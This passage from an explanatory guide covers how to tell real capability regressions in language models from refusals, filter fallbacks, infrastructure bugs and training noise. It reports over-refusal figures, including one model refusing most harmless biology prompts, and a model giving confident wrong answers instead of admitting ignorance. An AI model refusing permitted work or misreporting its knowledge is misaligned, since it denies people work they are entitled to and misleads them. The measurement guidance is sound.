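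| Format | The right answer in the wrong form | An explicit description of the form | The version can do the task but needs clearer instructions |
| Truncation | The answer stops before the end | A higher limit on length or turns | The version can do the task at a higher cost |
| Grader error | A right answer in the form requested | Nothing, apart from correcting the mark | The loss was never real |

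Searching answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" is an unreliable way to measure refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared this method with judging each answer as a whole. The phrase search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% when the true rate was nearer 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. It gave Claude Opus 5 a rate of 7.0% instead of 11.5%, because that model refused in more conversational language. Comparing the two models by phrase search would have shown a gap of almost 26 points instead of about 9.

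After labelling, the tester should report how many questions each version answered correctly, answered wrongly and refused. A single percentage doesn't show whether a drop came from mistakes or refusals.

### A worked example

In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the new version had 60 losses and 42 gains. Suppose a reader labels the losses and finds 25 refusals, 10 format errors and 25 wrong answers. The reader can't subtract the 25 wrong answers from the 42 gains and conclude that the new version has improved by 1.7 points, because the gains haven't been labelled and some may also come from changes in refusals or formatting.

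That comparison removes refusals and format errors from one side only. Each gain is a question that the old version failed, and it may have failed some of them by refusing or by using the wrong format. The conclusion depends on how many:

| Old version's failures among the 42 gains | Wrong answers, new version against old | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 42 wrong answers | 25 against 42 | The new version looks better (two-sided p = 0.0498) |
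| 22 wrong answers, 20 refusals or format errors | 25 against 22 | No clear difference (one-sided p = 0.39) |
| 12 wrong answers, 30 refusals or format errors | 25 against 12 | The new version looks worse (one-sided p = 0.024) |

The same 60 losses are therefore compatible with an improvement, no change or a decline.

Real gains can also come from changed behaviour. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% on questions that required searching Wikipedia. The software around the model expected answers in a fixed format, and in at least one case the March version found the right answer but the software couldn't read it. Guessing more often can also raise a score. On a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5. But of the questions it didn't get right, Fable 5.1 gave a wrong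 answer to 72.6% instead of admitting that it didn't know, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. Some of its extra correct answers may therefore be lucky guesses.

A tester who leaves out refusals also can't tell whether the model would have answered those questions correctly. If the model gets 20 right and 5 wrong when the 25 refused questions are reworded neutrally, the 5 count as wrong answers, bringing that total to 30. The tester has to retry the old version's refusals in the same way. The 108 questions that both versions failed also need labels, because one version may have refused a question that the other got wrong.

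### What a retry can prove

Retrying only the new version's failures will make it look better than it is. If a version has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and fails once, it has a 97% chance of at least one success in five more tries. Random guessing among four answer options succeeds at least once in five tries 76% of the time. Testers should therefore give both versions the same number of retries under the same prompts and compare how often each succeeds, instead of counting any success as a recovery.

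The rewording must not make the task easier. Replacing "kill the process" with "stop the program" leaves a programming question unchanged, but naming the faulty function gives away part of the answer. Retries that allow the model more work need similar care. If the new version matches the old one only after twice as much work, it has kept the ability but become less efficient. The earlier suggestion to let GPT-6 Astra take more turns on office tasks is a retry of this kind.

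If the new version consistently succeeds on a fair retry, that is strong evidence that it still has the ability. Consistent failure is weaker evidence of a loss, because the tester has tried only a few of the possible prompts. A real loss is more likely if the new version keeps failing across several wordings, at its highest effort and with a clear format, while the old version succeeds under the same conditions. A pattern in the new version's mistakes, such as dropping a carried digit in long additions, is further evidence of a loss.

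### Refusals of harmless requests

Refusing harmless requests, or over-refusal, is easy to mistake for lost ability because the old version answered the same questions well. How common it is depends heavily on the questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, a model with open weights, refused 2.3% of 100,000 real user prompts in English, while Nemotron 3 Ultra refused 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B refused 4.3%. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so these figures are upper limits on over-refusal. If one version refused 2.3% of ordinary questions and the next refused 4.3%, the extra refusals could lower a score by two points.

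Refusal rates are much higher on harmless prompts that testers wrote to look harmful. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested six commercial models and found refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest, an older collection, but 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer one. A new version could therefore look unchanged on XSTest and much more cautious on FalseReject.

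Refusals are a particular problem in biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time when given harmless biological research prompts, with a confidence interval from 81.9% to 96.4%. That interval is too narrow because the 60 answers came from only 12 prompts, each answered five times. Wording had a larger effect on some other models. Amazon's Nova Pro refused at most 0.6% of the study's full set of prompts under each of four framings, but 86.7% under a fifth. If the framing changed in this way between two tests, an unchanged model would seem to have lost most of its ability in biology.

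Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 almost never refuses harmless requests. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), it refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test, which covers 16 sensitive areas in seven languages. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat website, it refused 0.34%, down from 0.59% for Fable 5. Anthropic ran these tests without the filters it adds to its products, which account for many of the refusals users see. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless but difficult prompts, the filter around Opus 5 blocked 17.4%, and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

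### What "with fallback" means

Filters can change a score even when the weights are identical. Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to approved users, while Fable is available to everyone. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%, a gap of about two standard errors. A tester who mistook Fable for the successor to Mythos might report a five-point regression.

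The cybersecurity filter first uses a probe to check the model's internal activity and flag anything that looks related to the subject. A second model then helps decide whether to block the request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked request returns a normal response marked as a refusal, and that harmless work can also trigger the filters. The customer can have the server send the blocked request to another Claude model, known as the fallback. Without a fallback, the refusal typically scores zero. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a guide to the British government's model-testing software, calls this indistinguishable from a genuine failure.

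A score "with fallback" therefore belongs to a combination of models. One example is the 53 points that tied Fable 5.1 with Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in September. When Artificial Analysis first tested Fable 5.1, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, and these models wrote about 4% of the output. In its June test of Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) used only Opus 4.8 as the fallback, on about 8% of tasks. Because one figure is a share of output and the other a share of tasks, they don't show that fallback has become rarer.

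*Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI, gives scores under two rules. Vals AI first accepted the fallback's answers, then counted every task that used a fallback as a failure.

| Benchmark | Fallback accepted (%) | Fallback counted as failure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (a composite) | 67.87 | 66.85 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02 | 79.03 |
| SRE Bench | 22.90 | 10.69 |

Comparing a score with fallback to one without it can create a false decline. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports 80.52% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with fallback, so comparing that with Fable 5.1's 79.03% without fallback would suggest a small loss. When both models use fallback, Fable 5.1 leads by 4.5 points. Some of that lead may come from Opus 5, a newer fallback model that Fable 5 didn't have.

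Scoring a model only on the tasks it handled alone can still mislead, because those tasks may be easier than the ones the filter blocked. On SRE Bench, 195 of the 262 tasks used a fallback, and Fable 5.1 completed 28 of the other 67, or 42%. The biology company LatchBio had the same difficulty when it compared Fable 5.1 with Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one benchmark. A comparison is fairer if it uses only the questions that both versions answered without a fallback, but its conclusions apply only to questions of that kind.

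The harness also affects the filters. On another of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Opus 5, by contrast, had refused more often in Claude Code on every benchmark outside biosecurity. The choice of harness could therefore make either model look worse.

Testers should record which model answered each request, because a single flagged step can affect the rest of a task. After a substitute model answers a flagged request, Anthropic's server may send later requests in the same conversation straight to that substitute for about an hour.

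### Whether a worse default is a regression

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) distinguish what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. In an October 2023 talk, they said there was no evidence that GPT-4's capabilities had declined, but that users needed slightly different prompts to bring them out. On this view, a changed default that users can work around isn't a loss of capability.

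The opposing view judges a model by what users receive. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would have seen most of it fail in June, and knowing that the underlying code was correct would have been little help. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that changed behaviour can hurt users about as much as lost ability. Willison (2023), a software developer, doubted that GPT-4 had got weaker but asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that kept changing without documentation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a similar argument about Fable 5, whose score on the science test GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The article argues that testers should report how much of a model's capability users can count on.

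The disagreement is partly about which conditions are fair. Using the same prompt for both versions favours the old one if people have spent months adapting the prompt to it. Using the best prompt for each measures ability better but ignores the work of finding a new prompt. A tester can report both results and describe a drop that appears only with the old prompt as a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. A new prompt may not help if the drop comes from a filter that users can't turn off. When Fable 5.1 blocks a biologist's harmless requests, the product is less useful to that biologist, even if the model behind the filter is better than the one it replaced.

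## Checking a deployed model that seems to have declined

Users sometimes complain that a model has got worse when its developer hasn't announced a new version. The weights may well be the same, but other parts of the service can change without notice.

| What can change | How answers can get worse | What a user can try |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, which decides which server handles a request | Some requests reach a server with the wrong setup | Ask the same question in many new sessions |
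| Numerical precision | Cheaper or faulty arithmetic makes the model pick different words | Compare many answers with ones saved earlier |
| Caching, which stores processed text for reuse | The software drops part of the conversation | Compare a resumed session with a new one |
| System prompt | A new instruction, such as a length limit, gets in the way of the work | Use the API (the interface for developers' own software), which leaves out the product's prompt |
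| Default effort | The model thinks less before it answers | Set the effort explicitly |

People can also change how they use a model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy fell within the first 20 turns of a conversation even when the tasks got no harder. In a replay of some of the sessions, the answers' measured coherence and stability rose while accuracy fell, so the decline wasn't apparent from the text. Someone who has moved from short questions to long sessions could therefore get worse answers from an unchanged model.

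### Three faults in August and September 2025

In August 2025, users began reporting that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. That September, Anthropic published an account that traced the problem to three separate faults in its servers.

The first began on 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A small share of misrouted requests can affect many users. Even at 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one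 misrouted. In practice, some users were affected much more than others, because once a server had handled a request, it usually handled the follow-up messages too.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's chips. The software then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

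The third fault came from new code for choosing the next token. Parts of the program had used different numerical precision, so they could identify different tokens as the most likely. Anthropic's engineers fixed this in the new code and also removed an older workaround. That exposed a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, sometimes depending on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models.

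Anthropic's evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which users had seen problems. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

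The growing number of complaints led Anthropic to investigate in late August. In its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. It has since added a test for unexpected characters, and it said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the servers its customers use.

Unit tests, which check one small piece of software at a time, may be a better way to catch such bugs than improved evaluations. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticised the apparent lack of them. A test that compared the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation could have found wrong results directly, without relying on a drop in a benchmark score. The test would have had to use the particular batch sizes and model configurations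 that made the shortcut fail.

### How the average hides a fault

Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose they would have scored 10 points lower on a benchmark. In the worst hour, the average for all requests would have fallen by 0.16 × 10, or 1.6 points. If 10% of answers flip between runs, the formula for paired comparisons gives the number of questions needed to detect that drop with a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power:

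n = 0.1 × (2.49 / 0.016)² ≈ 2,400

Earlier in August, when 0.8% of requests were affected, the average score would have fallen by 0.08 points. Detecting that drop would have taken about 970,000 questions, more than almost any evaluation has.

The drop is much easier to find if the tester can separate the affected requests. On the faulty servers alone, the drop would be the full 10 points, and about 120 questions would be enough to detect it even if 20% of the answers flipped. A company can learn more by testing each type of server separately than by adding questions to an overall test. Outsiders can't usually choose the server, but they can compare companies that offer the same model. On Amazon's service, at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, so a comparison with Anthropic's own service on 31 August might have revealed the difference.

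A tester who asked even 2,400 questions could miss the fault by asking them all in one session. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so the tester would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no decline and a 16% chance of seeing the full 10-point decline. Opening a new session for each question avoids this.

### Three product changes in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to three changes in the software around the model. None of these changes affected the API, so a developer who ran the same tasks through the API with fixed settings should have seen no decline.

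On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium, because long thinking could make the program seem frozen. Users soon said that it felt less intelligent. Anthropic's tests had already shown slightly weaker results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company had judged the trade-off worthwhile. It announced the change within the program and made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April, after more complaints, it reversed the decision.

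A change on 26 March was meant to save money by deleting Claude's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program also deleted it on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and use odd tools. They also reached their usage limits faster, probably because the server had to keep reprocessing text that would otherwise have been cached.

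The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause after they began looking. Idle sessions are common among some heavy users, although Anthropic calls them a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new ones.

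On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make the new Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests beforehand had shown no decline. When complaints continued, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered the results of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

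The evidence for that 3% drop is hard to judge because Anthropic doesn't report how large the evaluation was or how many others it ran. If it ran many, at least one score would probably have dropped by chance, though the similar drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation. If the 3% means three percentage points, detecting it reliably at a 10% flip rate would take about 690 questions, so smaller tests could easily have failed to detect the drop for weeks.

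According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic missed all three problems because its staff used different builds of the program from those customers used. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning bug stayed hidden in most sessions even when engineers tested the public build. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public build, test every change to the system prompt on each model, and release changes that might reduce quality more gradually.

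### Setting up a monitor

A company that depends on a model can check it without waiting for the developer to confirm a problem. It needs to start while the model is working well, because it can't recreate a missing baseline later. A basic procedure has six steps:

1. Write a private set of questions with checkable answers, based on the company's own work. Include long conversations and sessions resumed after a break if employees use them.
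2. Run the set at least ten times and keep every answer as a baseline.
3. Fix the effort, prompt and other settings instead of accepting the defaults. Log them with the model's exact name, the software version, the time, the tokens used and any errors or refusals.
4. Repeat the runs on a schedule, at different times of day, with a new session for each question unless the question is about a longer conversation.
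5. Before the first comparison, choose the statistical test, the threshold for an alarm and the smallest decline that would matter.
6. After an alarm, run the set again, read the flips and try the same questions through another route, such as the API instead of the product.

Running 500 questions five times before the suspected change and five times after it gives about the same precision for detecting a 1.6-point drop as using 2,400 different questions. Repeated runs can replace extra questions because only performance on these particular questions matters here. However, the later runs have to take place while the fault is present. A problem that lasts an hour will be much harder to see in a weekly average.

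A second monitor that uses the product's default settings is worth running. A monitor that always used high effort would have missed the March change to Claude Code's default effort, which affected most users. Running both would have shown that the default had changed and the model hadn't.

A language model that marks the answers can also change. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, suggests keeping a fixed set of human-marked answers and regularly having the current grader mark them again. The tested model can't affect the marks on those old answers, so any shift must come from the grader. In Li's experiments, this method identified a new version of the grader in all 60 runs. When a stricter prompt changed the marks, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs.

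Li also found that a monitor should test each topic separately. When a mild decline affected only one topic, a single test across all topics never detected it with any of the three budgets Li tried. Separate tests for each topic detected it with the same budgets, even after a correction for the number of tests.

### Why daily tests raise false alarms

Suppose the company runs a test every day at the 5% level. If nothing changes and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

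1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

or 79%. The problem also occurs in practice. Li checked the gap between a grader's marks and people's marks after every new result, using an ordinary test at the 5% level. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the sequences in which nothing had changed. Of its 60 apparent detections of a real change, 16 came before the change had happened.

One simple remedy is to act only after two alarms in a row, which lowers the chance of a false alarm during the month from 79% to about 7%. The Bonferroni correction instead requires a p-value below 0.0017 on any day when there are 30 daily tests. Each test then needs about 2.3 times as many questions to keep 80% power. Both methods limit false alarms over a fixed month, but most monitors run indefinitely.

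Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks. Li's method belongs to a family of these tests that work like a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and, at each flip, bets a fifth of the current total that the new answer is the wrong one. The total grows by a fifth if it is and shrinks by a fifth if it isn't. If the model hasn't changed, both outcomes are equally likely, so the total doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of its ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check the total after every question and raise the alarm if it reaches $20.

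If the model does get worse, the money tends to grow. If 10% of answers flip and 60% of those flips are losses (a two-point decline), the money reaches $20 after about 150 flips on average, or 1,500 questions, though bad luck can make this take much longer. The best stake depends on the size of the decline, which nobody knows in advance, so Li's method adjusts each stake based on earlier results.

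The guarantee holds only if the bets are fair when the model hasn't changed. If the company keeps comparing new answers with one unusually good baseline run, losses will outnumber gains even for an unchanged model, and the test will eventually raise a false alarm. Averaging many baseline runs makes this less likely. Li also allows a margin, counting a drop below the baseline as evidence of decline only if it exceeds 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that margin, the test would miss the 1.6-point drop in the earlier example, so a company that cares about small declines needs a more precise baseline instead.

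### Checking whether an interface still serves the same model

Outsiders can also test for a change in the model without marking any answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares many answers from an API with many from a reference, which can be a copy of the original weights or the same API at an earlier date. The test takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character or token. If both sets come from the same model, pairs with one answer from each set should match at about as many positions as pairs from within one set. The p-value comes from a permutation test that shuffles answers between the two sets.

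With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically detected altered models 77.4% of the time. The alterations included compression and watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 versions of Meta's Llama models offered by nine companies, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

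A difference doesn't mean the model is worse. On a programming test, the distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. The method was also much weaker at distinguishing full-precision weights from 16-bit ones.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method, which uses the probabilities that some APIs return with each token. The test sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the probabilities of the most likely candidates. The probabilities vary slightly between requests because of rounding, so the test compares averages over many requests. It could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing and $332 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions.

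The team checked 189 model endpoints (each a particular model run by a particular company) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with open weights, which users might expect to stay the same. No company confirmed a change. Two declined to give details, and two didn't reply. The team had set a very strict threshold to avoid false alarms, but without confirmation nobody knows how many of the 37 changes were real or how many others the team missed.

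Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned these probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer, so even a tiny change in the model can alter which is more likely. To find them, the researchers send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce different answers. They tried the method on 131 endpoints, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as other methods that use only the output. For models with open weights, an auditor can also run a trusted copy and check how likely it would have been to write the API's answers, as *DiFR* (2025) describes.

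All these methods can detect harmless hardware changes as well as harmful ones, so an alarm is a reason to run the private question set. They can also miss faults like Anthropic's. When 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, a monitor that sent 24 independent requests a day had an 82% chance of missing those servers on a given day. Checking the API would not have revealed the spring 2026 changes, because they were in Claude Code. A test of the first token can't reveal a bug that begins only after an hour's break. Auditors should decide whether to measure differences from a reference or drift over time, since *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found that the two measures can rank providers differently.

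### How much user complaints are worth

In both of Anthropic's cases, users noticed a real decline before the company's tests detected it. These cases don't show how often complaints are right, because companies rarely publish detailed accounts of complaints that turned out to be unfounded. People who notice no change also have little reason to post about it.

Complaints would continue even if quality never changed. Suppose a million people each ask a model 20 questions in one day, and it fails 10% of them at random. About 2,400 people will see at least seven failures, and some will reasonably conclude that the model has got worse. Expectations also rise, because people are impressed when a new model does tasks that its predecessor couldn't, and they then give it harder ones. As the novelty wears off, they pay more attention to its mistakes.

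These effects make the number of complaints a weak signal, especially after a widely discussed update. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first reports from ordinary variation in feedback. Specific reports are much stronger evidence. Rising expectations can't easily explain Thai characters in an English answer, or a problem that starts suddenly on the same date for people who haven't read each other's posts. Logs also let others check whether behaviour changed, though the user's tasks may have changed as well. During the Claude Code dispute, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,000 tool calls, according to the personal blog ice-ice-bear (2026).

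Dismissing complaints can also damage users' trust. Fortune (2026) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response, and that a senior AI executive at AMD called Claude Code unusable for complex engineering tasks. A company can take such reports seriously, without assuming they are right, by rerunning a few reproducible examples under the users' exact conditions.

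Users are in a worse position to identify the cause. To someone using Claude Code in April 2026, lower effort, missing reasoning and a limit on length could all look like a weaker model. Anthropic says it never intentionally reduces the quality of its models, including in response to high demand. The detailed technical explanations in its two accounts fit the reported symptoms, but outsiders can't check the company's servers. Users who document problems well can show that the service got worse, but finding out why usually requires access to the list of recent changes and the ability to undo them one at a time.

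## Designing an experiment that isolates safety training

To find out whether safety training lowered a model's ability, someone has to run an ablation, which means training the model again without it and comparing the results.

Comparing two released versions of a model can't isolate the effect of safety training, because the pretraining data, architecture, other post-training, system prompt and filters may have changed too. If a developer doubles the safety data and halves the mathematics data, a lower mathematics score could come from either change.

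Even minor changes can affect a model's scores. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for post-training, compares five chat templates, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. With the same training data, the average score ranged from 51.6 to 53.0 across the templates.

### The alignment tax as a difference between training runs

Papers often define the alignment tax as the score before safety training minus the score after it, as *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does. This difference measures the drop but doesn't establish its cause, because further training of almost any kind can make a model forget. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports forgetting after supervised fine-tuning on ordinary tasks such as following instructions and arithmetic. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the same definition but says it directly attributes the loss to safety alignment.

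A causal definition compares two ways of training the same model:

alignment tax = average score without the safety ingredient − average score with it

Both averages are taken over repeated training runs, and the two groups of runs differ only in the safety ingredient. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (Huang, 2026) likewise defines the difference between any two models as the gap between averages over many runs. A negative tax means that the safety ingredient improved the score.

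The answer also depends on whether the experiment removes the safety data or replaces it. Removing it shows what a developer would gain by skipping it, while replacing it with the same amount of other data shows the effect of its content.

### Three arms from one checkpoint

An arm is a group of runs that get the same treatment. The basic experiment has three, all starting from the same checkpoint:

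- **No further training:** the tester scores the checkpoint as it is.
- **Neutral data:** the model trains on material that has nothing to do with safety.
- **Safety data:** the model trains on the safety material, with the same number of steps and the same settings.

The neutral and safety data should match in number of examples, length and format. *ThinkSafe* (2026), for example, retrained a rival safety method on its own set of prompts because the original comparison had used different amounts of data.

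Choosing the neutral data is hard because both its subject and its style can affect the result. Mathematics problems, for example, would raise the mathematics score and make the safety data look harmful by comparison. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models on DirectRefusal, a dataset that gives every harmful question the same short reasoning followed by a refusal. A model trained on it may learn to reason briefly about everything. A tester could check this by adding an arm with equally short reasoning before answers to harmless questions. If the model in that arm lost as much ability, the cause would be the short reasoning rather than the refusals.

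Another useful arm of the experiment trains the model on its own answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 14,600 harmless questions and answers, and it became much more willing to fulfil harmful requests. It changed far less when they used the same questions with answers the model had written itself. This control separates the effect of unfamiliar text from the effect of the training procedure itself. They used it to study a loss of safety, but it would also work for a loss of ability.

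Before training starts, the tester should choose the capability tests and decide what will count as a failed measurement. *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) committed its criteria before each run. It withheld any result where more than 5% of the outputs were cut off or fewer than 90% were readable by the scoring program, and it kept in the analysis the checkpoints that failed its criteria.

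Refusals need a separate score, since a model that declines a question may still know the answer. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that refusals of culturally sensitive questions rose across the training stages of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, while accuracy on the questions it answered didn't fall. The paper calls the extra refusals a "safety tax", so its figures for this tax don't measure lost ability.

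The experiment also has to measure safety, because training that teaches a model nothing usually doesn't harm its abilities either. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a form of fine-tuning that left a model's average reasoning score at 58.0%, compared with 57.8% before. But the model's safety score also stayed at 38.3%, so the result doesn't show that a model can be made safer without reasoning worse.

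Safety scores should be kept separate from ability scores, because averaging them together can make a drop in safety look like a loss of ability. In *Tulu 3*, removing the safety data lowers the published average from 60.1 to 58.0. Safety is one of the 12 scores in that average, and its fall from 93.1 to 74.7 accounts for about 1.5 of the 2.1 points.

### A worked example

Suppose the three arms produce these average scores on the capability tests, with three training runs each for the neutral and safety arms:

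| Arm | Score | Change from the starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.0 | |
| Neutral data | 61.2 | −0.8 |
| Safety data | 60.1 | −1.9 |

A before-and-after comparison would attribute a drop of 1.9 points to safety training. The neutral arm shows that further training alone accounts for 0.8 points of that drop, which leaves 1.1 points for the safety content.

The three runs in an arm differ only in their random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples. Suppose their scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points in each arm. The standard error of the 1.1-point difference is then

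√(0.6² / 3 + 0.6² / 3) = 0.49

With so few runs, the standard deviation is uncertain, so the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 from the t-distribution instead of 1.96. The margin of error is 2.78 × 0.49, or about 1.4 points, and the interval runs from a gain of 0.3 to a loss of 2.5. It includes zero, so the experiment hasn't shown that the safety content caused a loss. It also hasn't shown that any loss is negligible, since a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points would fail.

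The before-and-after comparison would have looked more convincing because the starting checkpoint is a single fixed model and only the safety arm varies between seeds. The 1.9-point drop has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so a tester without the neutral arm would have reported a statistically significant alignment tax.

With three seeds per arm, the experiment has about a 40% chance of detecting a true drop of 1.1 points. Six seeds per arm would raise that to about 80% and narrow the margin of error to 0.8 points. These figures include only variation between training runs, and the choice of questions adds a little more uncertainty.

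### Why more questions can't replace more training runs

Training runs cost much more than test questions, so a tester might train each arm once and test it on thousands of questions. Suppose the tester uses 10,000 questions and finds the same 1.1-point difference, with 10% of the answers flipping between right and wrong. The paired standard error is 0.32 points, so the difference is 3.5 standard errors and highly significant.

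That result shows that the two checkpoints differ, but two checkpoints from the same arm would also differ if they were trained with different seeds. With a seed standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of √2 × 0.6, or 0.85 points, from seeds alone. Error from the questions raises this to 0.91 points, so the observed difference is only 1.2 standard errors. Using 100,000 questions would lower the total to 0.85, and more questions could not lower it further. Training each arm three times would bring it below 0.6.

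Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks fine-tuning a model to reason in Greek and built five new training sets to improve its accuracy before they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The scores on 1,000 questions were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than any effect they had been trying to explain. The usual margin of error for a test of that size is about 3.4 points. Part of the low score probably reflects behaviour rather than ability, because the model from that run failed to answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

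They calculate that detecting a 3.2-point effect with 90% power would take about 40 seeds per arm, more than they could run. That number is uncertain because it is based on a standard deviation of 4.4 points estimated from only three runs, and the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Seed variation differs a lot between setups, so a tester can't borrow a figure from another study. *Tulu 3* reports average scores of 59.8 to 60.1 across five runs of its 8-billion-parameter model, and 70.0 to 72.6 across three runs of its 70-billion-parameter model. A one-point drop from safety training would be noticeable in the smaller model but hard to distinguish from seed variation in the larger one. Safety scores also vary with the seed. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, a model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on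 the seed.

An average can also hide failed runs. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, repeatedly trained a model to detect made-up answers. Most runs scored about 97%, but about one in five fell well short, some close to chance. At that rate, an arm of three runs has a 49% chance of including at least one failure. If the only failure were in the safety arm, it would look like a large alignment tax. Testers should therefore publish the score of every run, which few developers do. Choi and colleagues checked the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models and found only three that reported more than one training run.

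Where possible, the runs should vary in more than the seed. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that letting more things vary between runs, such as the data sample and the starting weights, brought an estimate that takes little compute closer to an ideal one that takes 51 times as much. For safety training, each run could draw its examples from a larger pool, so the result would apply to that kind of safety data instead of one particular list of examples.

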